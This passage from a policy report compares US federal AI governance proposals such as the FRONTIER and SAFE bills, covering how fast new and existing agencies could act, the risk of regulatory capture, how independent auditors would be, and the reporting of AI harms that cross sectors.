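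The broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about seven times its current budget. But an authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to include the money in a spending bill. Blumenthal's 2023 warning applies to these proposals too.

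Existing regulators can act sooner than a new body when their powers already cover a harm, because a new body has to hire people and write rules first. FRONTIER would allow 180 days for its main rules and a year before the larger developers had to publish their frameworks. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months, although the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait SAFE's biggest problem.

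However, giving the job to an existing agency does not guarantee speed. Congress told CISA in 2022 to collect reports of cyberattacks, and the agency still had not issued the final rule in December 2026. An agency can be slow because it is new, but staff shortages and objections from the companies it regulates can also cause delays.

### Which design is easiest to capture?

AI companies have helped design their own regulation. Altman asked for an agency in 2023. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic then wrote a whole bill. The companies' involvement is not proof of bad faith, since they know things that lawmakers need to know. But a regulator that starts with the companies' definitions may find those definitions hard to change.

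A single agency is easier for companies to influence than several, and it would regulate only a handful of very rich ones. Its experts would also have good reason to want jobs at those companies later. Critics of licensing argue that it could protect large developers from smaller rivals, which may find the paperwork harder to afford. FRONTIER reduces that risk by reserving its most expensive duties for companies that have spent billions on AI.

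FRONTIER creates another risk by having developers choose and pay the organisations that check them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies that took fees from the sellers of mortgage bonds gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. FRONTIER offers some protection by barring auditors from having a financial stake in the developer or charging fees that depend on the result. The under secretary could also revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe, and GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent.

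SAFE's government evaluators would not need to please a client, but they would work inside the companies every day and might come to see the risks as the companies do. The FDA, Tutt's model, has combined the two approaches since 1992. Its own staff review drugs, while fees from manufacturers pay for nearly half of its budget. The fees have made reviews faster, but critics have complained ever since that they have also made the agency too friendly to the industry.

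Sector regulators can also be captured, often by the banks or hospitals they oversee rather than by AI developers. A captured regulator may be willing to act against an AI company on behalf of an industry it knows well, but slower to punish a bank that used the company's model carelessly.

Safety groups and Congress also have some influence. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that when the June draft came out, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of FRONTIER's Democratic sponsors, pushed for rules to keep models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The proposals have become stricter since June, while the companies have lobbied throughout.

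### Harms that cross sectors

The best argument for a central body is that a bank, a school and a hospital may all be using the same model. If the model has a fault, each regulator may see only one puzzling case and have no reason to contact the others. The developer may see all three cases, but it also has the most to lose from reporting them.

Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining such reports in any of the 20 jurisdictions. Even in the EU, each company reports only on its own model or service. It is therefore unclear where to report a fault that appears in several developers' models, or that harms the same group of people through several products.

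FRONTIER's under secretary would come closer to filling this role, because every frontier developer would send reports to one office, which would give Congress and the president combined figures on those reports once a year, starting by January 2028. But the reports would mainly cover stolen models, loss of control and possible catastrophes. The bank's bad investment advice and the distress of ChatGPT's users would probably not qualify. To notice such harms, a central body would need a broader definition of an incident or a steady supply of reports from sector regulators.
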